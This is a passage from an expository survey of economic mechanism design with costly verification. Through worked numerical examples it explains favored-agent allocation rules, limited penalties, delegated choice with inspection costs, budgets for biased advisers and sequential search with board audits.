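People may also dislike hiding bad news, and Osun and Ozbay study commitment with such agents in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that hiding a rejection troubles a professor as much as losing 15 in salary. Without commitment he still hides it, because 50 − 15 is more than the 30 he would get by showing it. But a dean who can commit could promise 40 for bad news and 55 for silence, and he would then be willing to show the rejection. Her average loss would fall from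 150 to 37.5. Commitment was worthless in the original example because she had to pay at least as much for bad news as for silence, and she no longer has to.

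## A dean who pays to check what departments claim

The departments in the previous section could sometimes prove how good their candidate was. Now suppose no department has proof, but the dean can find out the truth at a cost, for example by interviewing the candidate or hiring outside reviewers. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, find her best rule. She names one department as the default and gives it the post without a check unless another department makes a strong enough claim. If one does, she checks whichever department claims the most.

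### One post and no payments

As before, every department wants the post whatever its x, and the values are independent. Each department knows its own x, and the dean can pay c to learn it exactly.

She cannot sell the post. Ben-Porath and colleagues mention similar cases, such as a government choosing a town for a new hospital. Charging the towns could defeat the purpose if the hospital is meant to serve the poor. If what a department would pay is unrelated to x, an auction is no better for the dean than a random draw.

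The dean would gain nothing from holding several rounds of claims and checks. She needs only to ask each department for its x, check at most one department, and give that department the post if it told the truth. The usual revelation principle does not cover mechanisms with checks, so Ben-Porath and colleagues prove this separately.

### What a lie can gain

Let P(x) be the probability that a department worth x wins the post when everyone is honest, averaged over what the others might report. Let Q(x) be the probability that it is checked and wins. A department that falsely claims x wins only if the dean doesn't check it, so its chance is P(x) − Q(x).

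This chance does not depend on the department's true value. An undetected lie brings the post and a detected lie brings nothing, whoever tells it. All departments therefore face the same best lie, and the one most tempted by it is the one with the lowest chance of winning honestly. If m is that lowest chance, honesty is best for everyone exactly when

P(x) − Q(x) ≤ m for every x

In other words, no claim may give a better chance of winning unchecked than the worst-placed type gets by telling the truth. Checks cost money, so the dean makes only as many as this condition requires, and Q(x) = P(x) − m. Her average payoff from a department worth x is then

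P(x)·x − c·Q(x) = P(x)·(x − c) + c·m

Raising m saves the dean money, because a department with a decent chance of winning honestly has less reason to lie and so needs fewer checks. But to raise m she has to give the post to weak departments more often.

### From checking every winner to naming a default

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the best rule by improving a simple one step by step. Suppose departments A and B have values uniform between 0 and 1, and c = 0.08. This is the two-project example with one project in each department, so the dean would get 1/2 on average by choosing blindly and 2/3 if checks were free.

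The dean starts by always checking the department with the higher claim and giving it the post if the claim is true. Nobody gains by lying, and she gets 2/3 − 0.08.

When both claims are below 0.08, a check costs more than the post can be worth. The dean would do better to leave the post empty, and better still to give it to one of the two departments at random. These changes add very little, because both values are below 0.08 less than 1% of the time.

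The next change, which saves more, is to always give the post to A when both claims are below 0.08. If B's claim is below 0.08, A then gets the post whatever it claims, so the dean has no reason to check A even when its claim is high. This saves her a check about 7% of the time.

Finally, she can raise the threshold that B's claim must exceed. Suppose B claims v. If she gives the post to A unchecked, she gets 1/2 on average. If she checks the higher claim, she avoids choosing A when A is worse than B. This happens with probability v, and A is then worse by v/2 on average, so the check gains her v²/2. This exceeds the cost c when v > √(2c) = 0.4.

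| Rule | Dean's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Choose blindly | 0.5000 |
| Always check the higher claim | 0.5867 |
| The same, but leave the post empty if both claims are below 0.08 | 0.5868 |
| The same, but choose at random if both claims are below 0.08 | 0.5871 |
| Give A the post unchecked if B claims less than 0.08 | 0.5930 |
| Give A the post unchecked if B claims less than 0.4 | 0.6080 |

Under the last rule, B falls below the bar 40% of the time, and the dean then gets 0.5 on average. Otherwise she pays for a check and gets the better department, which is worth 0.76 on average, or 0.68 after the cost. Her overall average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608. The worse department wins 8% of the time, but she spends an average of 0.048 on checks instead of 0.08.

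The benefit of having a default grows with the cost of a check.

| Cost of a check | Bar for B | How often she checks | Payoff with a default | Payoff if she always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.559 | 0.487 |
| 0.32 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.517 | 0.347 |
| 0.50 | 1 | never | 0.500 | 0.167 |

### Why no other rule does better

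Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favored-agent mechanism. In general, the dean compares net values, x − c, because departments may cost different amounts to check. They prove that a mechanism is optimal if and only if it is essentially a random choice among the best favored-agent mechanisms. For example, if A and B are alike, the dean does just as well tossing a coin to pick the default as always picking A.

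The proof first fixes the minimum chance m that each department must have. The dean would like to give the post to the department with the highest net value, but the minimum chances force her to let weak departments win sometimes. She loses least by doing this when every department's net value is low. Her best rule therefore sets a single bar, and if any department's net value is above it, the department with the highest net value wins. Departments below the bar get only their minimum chances.

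*A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a shorter proof of this step. Under any rule, the chance that a department worth more than a given amount wins is at most the chance that such a department exists. A rule with a bar reaches this limit for every amount above the bar.

The dean must still choose the minimum chances. For a given bar, her payoff is linear in them, so she loses nothing by giving one department, the default, all of the minimum chance and the others none. She could also set every minimum chance to zero, but then the post would stay empty whenever all departments were below the bar, and she would rather fill it.

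Honesty remains best even for a department that knows what the others have claimed. If B is below the bar, it gets nothing by being honest, but a check would expose any lie that cleared the bar. If B is below the bar, A gets the post whatever it says, and if B is above it, A cannot win by lying. Erlanson and Kleiner show more generally that for any rule that makes honesty best on average over the others' reports, the dean has an equivalent rule, with the same checking costs, that makes honesty best even when a department knows those reports.

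### The promise to check

The dean needs commitment here, though she gained nothing from it in the previous section. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) point out this difference between the two kinds of model. Suppose B claims 0.9 and A claims 0.3. If the dean expects honest claims, she learns nothing from checking B and would rather save the 0.08 it costs. But if the departments foresee this, both will claim to be worth 1, and she is back to choosing blindly. So she has to commit to paying for checks even though they never catch anyone lying.

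She must also keep her promise to the default department, A. If B claims 0.39, the post must go to A, although a candidate worth 0.39 would be better than many that A might have. She can make this promise easier to keep by asking A for a claim only if B clears the bar.

### Which department should be the default

To choose the default, the dean calculates a level t for each department. If that department were the default and another had the same checking cost, t is the claim at which she would be indifferent between giving the default the post unchecked and checking the higher claim:

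E[x] = E[max(x, t)] − c

The default should be the department with the highest t − c, and that t − c is also the net value that the others must exceed. The dean is reluctant to check a department with a high t − c, so she does best to make such a department the default, which she rarely has to check.

Departments that are expensive to check are therefore better defaults. Suppose A costs 0.18 to check and B costs 0.08, with uniform values as before. Then t − c is 0.42 for A and 0.32 for B. The dean gets 0.596 with A as the default and 0.571 with B.

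Better departments also make better defaults. So do more predictable ones, because checking them reveals less. If A's value is uniform between 0.25 and 0.75 and both departments cost 0.08 to check, A should be the default even though the two are equally good on average. B must then claim more than 0.53. A small chance of an outstanding candidate does not help a department become the default, since t depends only on the distribution of values below t.

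The default department is not always the most likely to win. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, the default is worth 1 on average and is very expensive to check. The other department's value is uniform between 0.99 and 1.99, and it costs almost nothing to check. The bar is 1, so the default wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. Still, every department would rather be the default.

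This gives departments a reason to make themselves hard to check, which harms the dean. She may want to modify the rule if that happens, or if other departments suspect her of bias towards the default. Ben-Porath and colleagues, who suggest this, still see similar rules in common use wherever an organization has a standard choice and examines only strong claims for special treatment.

### Keeping the post, fines and faulty checks

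The dean may have another use for the money. If leaving the post empty is worth less than 0.32 to her, the rule in the example does not change, and A sometimes gets the post when she would rather have left it empty. If it is worth more than 0.32, no department should be the default, and she should leave the post empty unless some department's net value exceeds the value of leaving it empty.

If she can also fine a department that lies, she can check less often. If every department values the post equally and the fine hurts as much as losing it, she needs to make only half of the checks. This is equivalent to a checking cost of 0.04, and she gets 0.634. Fines matter more in tax audits and loans, where the principal can also collect payments.

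Checks may be unreliable. If they are nearly perfect, something close to the same rule is still close to optimal. If they reveal nothing, the dean should give the post to the department with the highest average value. Ben-Porath and colleagues leave the cases in between open.

### Taking back part of the prize

In the cases so far, a department caught lying loses the whole post. But the truth often emerges only after the award, when the winner has already received some of the benefit. For example, a college can stop a weak student's scholarship but may not be able to recover what it has already paid.

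Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. The principal learns the winner's true value for free after the award and can destroy a fixed fraction of the winner's gain. If she gives the prize to the highest claimant, everyone claims the maximum. An honest weak applicant has almost no chance of winning, so he would rather exaggerate and have a real chance of keeping part of the prize. Once weak applicants exaggerate, average and strong ones have to do the same, and the winner is in effect a random applicant.

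To prevent this, the principal must give the weakest applicants a large enough chance of winning. If she can take back three quarters of the prize, a liar who wins keeps a quarter, so the weakest applicant's chance must be at least a quarter of the strongest applicant's.

With two applicants and uniform values, the principal does best to accept only claims between 0.44 and 0.78. The higher claim wins, with ties broken by lot, and she penalizes a winner who claimed more than both 0.44 and his true value. An applicant worth 0.2 claims 0.44 and wins 22% of the time. If he claimed 0.78, he would win 89% of the time but keep only a quarter of the prize, so his expected payoff is about 22% of the prize either way. The principal gets 0.650, close to the 0.667 she would get with full information.

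With three or more applicants, the two limits merge into one, and the best rule is a shortlist. In this example, the shortlist includes everyone who claims more than 2/3. With three applicants, each of the others has a 7% chance of being added. The principal draws the winner at random from the list, or from all the applicants if the list is empty.

This gives her 0.667, and she gets no more than that however many people apply, although the full-information benchmark is 0.75 with three applicants and 0.91 with ten. In a larger pool, a weak applicant has a smaller chance of winning honestly. To keep him honest, she must reduce the strongest applicants' chances in the same proportion, which cancels the benefit of having more of them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk see a similar effect in stories of personnel departments that throw away every fifth application. Discarding some applications at random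 before comparing the rest is another way to carry out the best rule for a large pool.

### Paying for checks with limited penalties

An employer may have to pay to check applicants, and she can dismiss a bad hire but not reclaim the salary. City University of Hong Kong's *Mechanism design with costly verification and limited punishment* (2020) gives this example in a summary of work by the economist Yunan Li. Li's *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (2017) shows that the best rule depends on the number of applicants.

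Suppose a check costs 0.08, the employer can take back 80% of the prize, and values are uniform. Li's formulas then give the following rules:

- With two applicants, she needs one bar, at about 0.45. If both are below it, she chooses at random without a check. Otherwise the higher claim wins, and she sometimes checks it.
- With three, she also needs an upper bar. If any applicants claim more than the upper bar, she picks one of them at random and always checks that person.
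- With four or more, the two bars meet at about 0.74 and she uses a shortlist.

With two applicants she gets about 0.596, less than the dean's 0.608, because a weaker penalty makes each check deter less, as if the check cost 0.1.

Weak penalties also limit how far the dean can favor one applicant. When a liar lost everything, she could give a weak B no chance. If B could keep a fifth of the prize after being caught, it would lie whenever telling the truth would get it nothing. In Li's model, the employer must therefore treat applicants who look alike beforehand more equally as penalties weaken, and if she uses a single bar, she eventually has to treat them identically.

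The preference for predictable applicants can also reverse. Li finds that when two groups have the same average value, the employer should favor the more predictable group if the pool is small and the riskier group if it is large. With a large pool, she chooses mostly from the top of the distribution, where the riskier group has more people.

### A fixed number of checks

A firm may have time for only a few checks, even if it would pay for more. Taori (2026) studies this limit in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification*, where a firm fills several identical posts from applicants who arrive one at a time. The firm must decide on each applicant immediately, and it has fewer checks than posts.

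Suppose three applicants with uniform values will arrive, and the firm has two posts and one check. It could hire the first applicant without a check, for an average value of 0.5. With two applicants left for one post, it should then hire the next one if a check confirms a value above 0.5, and otherwise hire the last. The second post then has an average value of 0.625, for a total of 1.125.

Alternatively, it could use its check on the first applicant if he claims more than 0.5. Half the time it hires someone worth 0.75 on average and fills the other post blindly, for a total of 1.25. Otherwise it turns him away and hires both of the others, for a total of 1. The average is again 1.125.

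Taori proves that this equality always holds when posts outnumber checks. The firm will have to fill some posts without a check in any case, so it doesn't matter whether it does so now or later. When there are as many checks as posts, it should never hire anyone without a check, unless it has as many posts left as applicants.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) extends the problem to a queue, where the principal can let applicants wait. There too, she considers only the highest claim and checks it only when she is about to make the award.

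### Votes that members can back with evidence

Some decisions don't involve awarding a prize. For example, a chief executive may have to decide whether to make an investment that would help some divisions and hurt others, with advice from board members who represent those divisions. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) show that her best rule is a form of voting. Each member can either cast a plain vote, which has a fixed weight, or claim a specific value, which counts at that value minus the cost of checking it. She invests if the total weight in favor exceeds the total against. She checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning the decision would have gone the other way if that member had cast a plain vote.

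Suppose there are two members. The investment's effect on each member's division is uniform between −1 and 1, the executive wants to maximize the sum of the two effects, and a check costs 0.08. A plain vote should then count as 0.32, and a member should make a specific claim only if the gain or loss is larger than 0.4, the same as the dean's bar. If one member claims a gain of 0.7 and the other a loss of 0.5, the weights after subtracting the cost of a check are 0.62 and 0.42, and the executive invests. She checks the gain because the investment would have lost by 0.32 to 0.42 if the first member had cast a plain vote. She does not check the loss because it did not change the outcome. If both members are in favor, she checks nothing.

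The plain vote has some weight even without evidence, for the same reason that the default department gets the post without a check. This gives members with weak information a better chance of getting their way honestly, so they have less reason to invent strong claims, and the executive can check strong claims less often.

Erlanson and Kleiner apply this to merger reviews by the European Commission, which gives no credit for efficiencies that the companies cannot verify. They suggest that the Commission might do better to assume a standard gain for every merger, even without documents. Companies would not need to lie to get this credit. The Commission could also discount claims that are expensive to verify and, before checking any, work out which ones would change its decision.

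### When the dean doesn't know the odds

The dean's bar of 0.4 depends on knowing that values are uniform. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a principal who only partially knows the distribution and wants the best worst-case result. They find that a favored-agent mechanism is still optimal, but that the default and the bar no longer depend on the cost of checking.

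Their rules give different bars in the two-department example, depending on what the dean knows:

- If she knows only that values lie between 0 and 1, B's net value must exceed 0, so B must claim more than 0.08. If the values are in fact uniform, she gets 0.593.
- If she also knows that both averages are 1/2 and that the values are independent, B's net value must exceed 1/2, so B must claim more than 0.58. With uniform values she gets 0.601.
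- If she knows the averages but the values may be related, no claim is high enough to clear the bar. She gives A the post without a check and gets 0.5.

The last rule guarantees her an average of 0.5 under any distribution that fits what she knows, but she gives up 0.108 if the values are uniform and independent. For the independent case, her lack of knowledge lowers her average by less than 0.01.

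### A review halfway through

*Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) studies an agency that funds one project over two periods, with a review in between. The researcher knows the project's quality x and always wants more money. The agency wants funding in each period to equal x, and its loss is the square of the difference. The review is free but imperfect, and better projects are more likely to pass.

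Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and is also the probability of a good review. If the agency learned only from the review, it would pay 1/2 in the first period, then 2/3 after a good review or 1/3 after a bad one. Its average total loss over the two periods would be 0.139.

It can do better by asking the researcher for x at the start and committing to these amounts:

| | Funding rule | If x = 1/4 | If x = 3/4 |
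|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.4 + 0.2x | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second period, good review | 0.8 − 0.2x | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Second period, bad review | 0.4 − 0.2x | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A researcher who reports a higher x gets more at first and exactly that much less later, whatever the review finds. He gains nothing by exaggerating, so he may as well be honest. The agency's average loss falls to 0.133.

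All of the improvement comes in the first period, when the loss falls from 0.083 to 0.053. In the second period the loss rises from 0.056 to 0.080, because the agency has to pay good projects less than it would like. Liu proves that under the best rule the agency always does better in the first period than in the second, even though it knows more after the review. The agency uses the prospect of the review to learn about the project beforehand.

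## An adviser whose recommendation is costly to inspect

The dean heard from several departments, each arguing for its own candidate. Many principals have only one adviser, who knows every option and has favorites among them. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the principal can check such an adviser's proposal at no cost. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' model of costly inspection adds a cost for every check.

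Inspecting option i costs c_i, and the values of different options are independent. The principal can inspect options that the agent did not mention, and she can adopt an option without inspecting it. Her payoff is the value x of the option she adopts minus her total inspection costs. She knows the distribution of x but nothing about the agent's tastes, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues judge a rule by her payoff when the agent's tastes are the worst possible for her. They consider only deterministic rules.

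When inspection is costly, the full-information benchmark is no longer a useful standard. Suppose there are 100 options, each independently worth 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The best of them is worth about 63 on average. If an inspection costs 62.8, a principal who inspects any option can keep at most 0.6 on average, while one who picks blindly gets 1. Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore compare simple rules with the best rule available to a principal who faces the same costs.

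### Why she needs both advice and inspection

Now let each of the 100 options be worth 1 with probability 1/100, and let an inspection cost 0.02. Without advice, an inspection costs twice its expected gain, so she does best to pick an option without inspecting any, which gives her 0.01 on average. With advice, she can promise to inspect whatever the agent proposes and adopt it if it is worth 1. He proposes a good option whenever there is one, which happens 63% of the time, and she pays for only one inspection, so she gets about 0.62. The ratio between these payoffs grows in proportion to the number of options, so a principal who relies only on her own inspections can do arbitrarily badly compared with one who takes advice.

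Always inspecting the proposal can be just as bad. If each option is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and an inspection costs 1, she gets at most 0 by inspecting, but 1/2 on average by picking an option at random.

### A limit on what any rule can guarantee

Let B be the highest average x of any single option. Let N be the average of the highest net value, x − c_i, among the options, counting a negative net value as zero. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee the principal more than B + N.

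The proof is difficult because she can learn a lot from the agent's message about an option she never inspects. Suppose there are ten options, each worth 1 with probability 5%, and inspections are free. She asks the agent to name one option, inspects the other nine, and adopts the named one only if the rest are worthless. When exactly one option is good, he has to name it to get anything adopted. On average she gets 0.315 from options she has not inspected, compared with 0.05 from picking one at random.

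In this example she learns about the named option by inspecting others that cost as much to inspect. The proof therefore divides the cases according to what she has inspected by the time she adopts an option:

- If she has inspected that option, or another that costs at least as much to inspect, she has paid at least its inspection cost. She keeps no more than its net value, so these cases contribute at most N.
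- If she has inspected only cheaper options, or none, consider an agent who always prefers options that are cheaper to inspect. Whether he can get a given option adopted in this way depends only on the values of the cheaper ones, so his success says nothing about that option's own x. It is worth its average, and these cases contribute at most B.

### The better of two simple policies

She can secure at least a third of B + N by choosing the better of two policies. One is to adopt the option with the highest average value without consulting anyone, which gives her B. The other is to inspect whatever the agent proposes and adopt it if its net value reaches a fixed threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee applies with net value in place of x, so the right threshold gives her at least N/2.

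She compares B with N/2 and uses the policy with the larger number. N is twice N/2, so B + N is at most three times the larger number. She therefore gets at least a third of what any rule could guarantee.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that this procedure cannot guarantee more than a third of the best policy's payoff. In their example, two long shots are each worth 100 with probability 1/100 and are free to inspect. A safe option is always worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The best policy is to inspect both long shots and take the safe option unseen if both fail, which gives 2.97 on average. The procedure compares B = 1 with N/2 = 0.995 and takes the safe option. Part of the loss arises because the procedure uses the inspection policy's guaranteed minimum instead of its actual payoff, which is 1.99 here. A principal who calculated that payoff would choose to inspect, but she would still get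 less than 2.97 because neither policy lets her try the long shots and then fall back on the safe option.

If all options cost the same to inspect, the guarantee rises to one half. If some message gets an option adopted without inspection, an agent who likes that option best will always send that message, and the principal gets at most B. If there is no such message, she pays for at least one inspection whenever she adopts something, so she gets at most N. The best rule therefore yields at most the larger of B and N, instead of their sum.

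The guarantee of a third also holds when inspections share costs, for instance when one site visit covers several options, as long as inspecting an additional option never lowers the total cost.

### When consulting the agent costs something

If an adviser charges a fee, the principal should compare it with what she could achieve by searching alone. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of that search problem in 1979, in which she must inspect an option before taking it. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) retell his example in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. Option A is worth 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to inspect. Option B is worth 240 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, and costs 20 to inspect.

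His rule gives each option a score σ, the sure payoff at which inspecting the option would only just be worthwhile:

c = E[max(x − σ, 0)]

She inspects options in descending order of their scores σ and stops once the best value she has found exceeds every remaining score. A scores 70 and B scores 140, so she should begin with B, although A is better on average and has a lower inspection cost. This gives her 78 on average. If she can take A without inspecting it, she can raise her average payoff to 90 by inspecting B and, if it turns out to be worthless, taking A, which is worth 77.5 on average.

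The general problem is NP-hard because an option can be taken without inspection. Beyhaghi and Cai report an approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best payoff in a reasonable time. The delegated problem is at least as hard, because a principal searches alone when the fee is high enough.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues give guarantees when the fee is fairly low or fairly high. If the fee is a fraction a of N, with a below 1/2, she can secure about (1 − 2a)/(3 − 4a) of the best payoff by choosing the better of searching alone and inspecting the agent's proposal. This share is a third when there is no fee, a quarter at a = 1/4 and a seventh at a = 0.4. If the fee is at least N minus what she could get alone, searching alone secures nearly half of the best payoff. They leave fees between these levels as an open problem, which arises only when she would get less than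 half of N by searching alone.

### The two projects with an inspection cost

In the two-project example, let each inspection cost c. Suppose the principal inspects whatever the agent proposes and accepts it if x ≥ t. He proposes nothing when neither project qualifies, so she pays for an inspection only with probability 1 − t². Her payoff is

(1 − t²)((1 + t)/2 − c)

At c = 0.05, the best threshold is about 0.35 and she gets 0.548, compared with 0.593 when inspection is free. When c is above about 0.106, this policy gives her less than the 1/2 she would get by picking blindly.

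She can also use a default, as the dean did. She takes project 1 unseen unless the agent proposes project 2 and an inspection shows that its x is at least 1/2 + c. He proposes project 2 only if he prefers it and it qualifies, and her payoff is

½ + ¼(½ − c)²

This is 0.551 at c = 0.05 and stays above 1/2 for any cost below 1/2. She inspects 22.5% of the time, compared with 88% under the threshold policy.

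She can instead ignore the agent. At c = 0.05 she inspects one project, keeps it if x is above 0.68, and takes the other without inspecting it if x is below 0.32. If x is between 0.32 and 0.68, she inspects the other as well and takes the better one.

| Cost of an inspection | Inspect whatever he proposes | Take project 1 unless project 2 qualifies | Ignore him and inspect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
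| 0 | 0.593 | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.575 | 0.558 | 0.632 |
| 0.05 | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.588 |
| 0.08 | 0.522 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| 0.106 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| 0.15 | 0.462 | 0.531 | 0.500 |

With only two projects, she does better alone than under either rule that uses the agent, unless an inspection costs more than about 0.085. At c = 0.05, he could not add much under any deterministic rule, because by the argument for equal costs none can guarantee more than 2/3 − 0.05 = 0.617 against every possible agent, and she can get 0.588 alone. She would do better with competing claimants, since the dean got 0.608 from two departments even at a cost of 0.08.

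The agent becomes valuable when there are many projects. With twenty projects and c = 0.05, she gets about 0.68 by inspecting alone, because she pays for each inspection. If she inspects only his proposal and sets a threshold of 0.83, she gets 0.84 and pays for at most one inspection.

### When she can inspect nothing but knows his bias

Sometimes nobody can inspect an option in time because its quality shows only after years of use. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study a principal in this position who can still predict how the agent's interests differ from hers. The agent values each option at y = x + b, where x is the option's value to the principal, which only he sees, and b is a bias they both know. The principal offers him a menu of permitted options.

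For example, an equipment operator cares about a machine's quality, while the firm cares about quality minus price. The operator's bias towards each machine is its price, which the firm can look up. Suppose a cheap machine costs 1 and has a quality between 5 and 7, and an expensive one costs 6 and has a quality between 8 and 10. The operator always picks the expensive machine, which is worth 3 to the firm on average. A budget of 5 rules out that machine, so the firm gets the cheap one, worth 5 on average. Because the bias is the price, a budget allows every option whose bias is below a fixed level. In another example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, a health service caps the price of the treatments a doctor may choose, because the doctor earns a share of the cost.

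Known bias can be worth a good deal even without a limit. In the two-project example, suppose the agent has no bias towards project 1 and a bias of b towards project 2, with b no greater than 1. If the principal allows both, she gets

2/3 − b²/2 + b³/3

If the principal lets the agent choose, her expected payoff is 0.583 when b = 1/2, nearly what she would get by inspecting at a cost of 0.05 per inspection. It falls to 1/2, the value of a blind pick, only when b = 1. The agent's choice is useful to her because he also cares about x.

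With more options and larger biases, the principal can do much worse than she would with full information. Suppose there are n options, each worth almost 1 to her with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and the agent's biases toward them are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent always takes the allowed option with the largest bias, so she gets about 1/n whatever menu she offers. With full information she would get at least 0.63.

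#### Why a budget secures a third

Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that, if the options' values are independent, some budget always gives the principal at least a third of what the best menu would. Let u be the highest bias on the best menu. The agent can take the option with that bias, so whatever he chooses gives him at least u. If he chooses an option with bias b, its value x to the principal must be at least u − b. The proof splits x into this guaranteed part and the surplus above it, and finds a budget that secures each part.

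A budget of u secures the whole surplus. It allows everything on the best menu, so the agent ends up with an option he likes at least as much as what he would get from that menu. That option's bias is at most u, so its x is at least his payoff from the best menu minus u, which is the surplus.

For the guaranteed part, let D be its average and set a lower budget of u − D/2. This budget may let in options that the best menu excludes. Because values are independent, the proof can fix those options at the values that are worst for the principal and keep only the one the agent likes best. There are then two cases:

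- If that option gives him at least u, his payoff is always at least u and the bias of his choice is at most u − D/2. She gets at least D/2.
- If it gives him less than u, it never draws him away from an option he would have chosen from the best menu. She keeps the guaranteed part from all the options within the budget, which comes to at least D/2, because the options above the budget contribute less than D/2 each time he picks one.

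The best menu is therefore worth at most the value of the higher budget plus twice the value of the lower one, and so at most three times the value of the better budget. In the hardest example, the best menu has three options that each add about 0.01 to her payoff. Any budget gives her only about 0.01, because it either excludes some of these options or allows a slightly more tempting one that adds little.

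#### An option she cannot forbid

The agent may have an alternative that the principal doesn't control, as when a customer can buy from another shop. The guarantee still holds if the alternative's value to him is fixed, but if that value is random, small differences in how much he likes the permitted options can decide whether he takes the alternative, and a budget may do very badly.

In an example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, the options vary widely in value. An available option worth 1 always beats the outside alternative, one worth 10 beats it a tenth of the time, one worth 100 a hundredth of the time, and so on. Each is available only a tenth of the time. With ten such options, the best menu gives the principal at least 0.65. A budget also lets in options that are always available and that the agent likes slightly more than all the cheaper ones, so the agent never proposes the cheaper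 ones. The best budget gives the principal about 0.19, and its share of the best payoff shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of options.

This requires extreme values, up to a billion in the example with ten options. If ρ is the highest possible x divided by the payoff from the best menu, the best budget secures a share of at least the order of log log ρ / log ρ, which falls very slowly as ρ grows. So the principal should worry about a random alternative mainly when most of her payoff comes from rare, enormous successes. Budgets can also fail when the options' values are correlated, because the agent's extra options can then be available when they do the most harm.

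#### Coming close to the best menu

Finding the best menu is NP-hard, but *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximation scheme for it. The scheme also covers random outside alternatives and biases for which the principal knows only the distribution.

The usual way to build such a scheme is to round the values so that a computer has fewer cases to consider. But even a tiny rounding error can change which of two nearly equal options the agent picks, and so change the principal's payoff a great deal. Bowers and colleagues show that these near-ties matter little under the best menu, because she gets most of her payoff when the agent also does well. Over any share of cases in which he does worst, her average payoff is at most twice her overall average, so his worst tenth of cases provide at most a fifth of her payoff.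 With a random outside alternative the limit is weaker, and his worst 1% of cases could provide up to 40%.

Near-ties between options are rare where the agent's payoff is high. If the chance that any one option gives him a payoff in a narrow top band is 1/100, the chance that two particular options both do so is 1/10,000. The algorithm can therefore add up the options' contributions in each band as if ties never happened. It tries many ways of dividing his payoffs into equally likely bands, and for each one it selects options much as in a knapsack problem. Finer bands bring the result closer to the best menu, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of bands. The resulting menu may also be harder for the principal to describe than a budget.

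### Searching until a deadline

So far the agent has known all his options from the start. In *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, Li and Libgober (2026) study an agent who finds one new project per period, such as a chief executive looking for a company to buy. Each project is good with probability q. The agent sees whether it is, but the board must pay c to learn the quality of the current project. The board can approve only one project in total and wants a good one, while the agent benefits equally from any approval and prefers it sooner. Li and Libgober mention Hewlett-Packard's 2011 purchase of Autonomy for $11 billion. Hewlett-Packard later wrote off $8.8 billion, and shareholders alleged that the board had allowed only six hours for the financial review.

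Suppose a good project is worth 1 to the board, a bad one is worth 0, and half of all projects are good. A check costs 0.5, and the board and the executive both discount payoffs by 20% per period. Li and Libgober's formulas then give a search of at most four periods. In the first three, the board approves only projects that the executive says are good, and it checks some of those claims at random. If it catches him lying, it never approves anything. In the fourth period, it approves whatever project he has found and does not check it.

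We can find the checking rates by working backwards from the deadline:

- In period 3, an executive with a bad project can wait one period for certain approval, which is worth 0.8 to him now. A lie succeeds only if the board does not check, so a 20% chance of a check is enough to make him willing to wait.
- In period 2, he expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 from the next period, which is worth 0.72 now. The board has to check 28% of claims.
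- In period 1, the same calculation makes waiting worth 0.688, and the board has to check 31.2% of claims.

Checks become less frequent because a liar who gets caught loses his whole future in the search, and that future is worth more as certain approval approaches. This is also why the board promises to approve at the deadline regardless of quality. The promise makes an executive with a bad project willing to say so earlier, which reduces the number of checks needed throughout the search. The board gives up little by making it, because the search reaches period 4 only one time in eight.

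The board's average payoff is 0.698, compared with 0.833 if it could see quality for free. If it checked every claim and never set a deadline, it would get 0.417, less than the 0.5 from approving the first project without checking it. The board should search longer when checks cost less. At a cost of 0.1 the deadline moves to period 20, and as the cost approaches zero the board's payoff approaches 0.833.

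The board must commit to approving a bad project at the deadline and to approving nothing after a lie, even if the next project might be good. Li and Libgober find that checking still declines under two weaker forms of commitment, although the rates change. They also point to evidence that boards monitor chief executives less over time. That evidence could also have other explanations. For example, a board may come to trust an executive who has done well.

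#### When a check costs more than the project is worth

If a check costs more than a good project is worth, the board can still gain from checks, but it should save them for later in the search. Early on, when the executive claims a project is good, the board approves it with some probability and otherwise ends the search with nothing. This deters an executive with a bad project from lying, because a lie could end the search, but it also means the board rejects some good projects.

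Checking in a later period protects good projects from this kind of rejection, which makes that period more valuable to the executive. He is then more willing to admit to bad projects in every earlier period, so the board can approve good ones more often. The later the check, the more periods benefit in this way. If half of all projects are good and a check costs 1.5 times the value of a good project, the board should start checking in period 2, provided that checks are worth using at all.

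#### When time is short

The pattern can reverse if bad projects do harm and the search has a fixed end. Suppose the numbers are as before, except that the board loses 1 from a bad project. With unlimited time, the board should set a deadline in period 10 and check less and less until then. With only two periods, the loss from approving a bad project at the end would be too large, so the board never does it. In period 2 the executive has nothing to lose by lying, so the board has to check every claim. In period 1 he can still hope for a good project, which makes waiting worth 0.4 to him, so the board has to check only 60% of claims.

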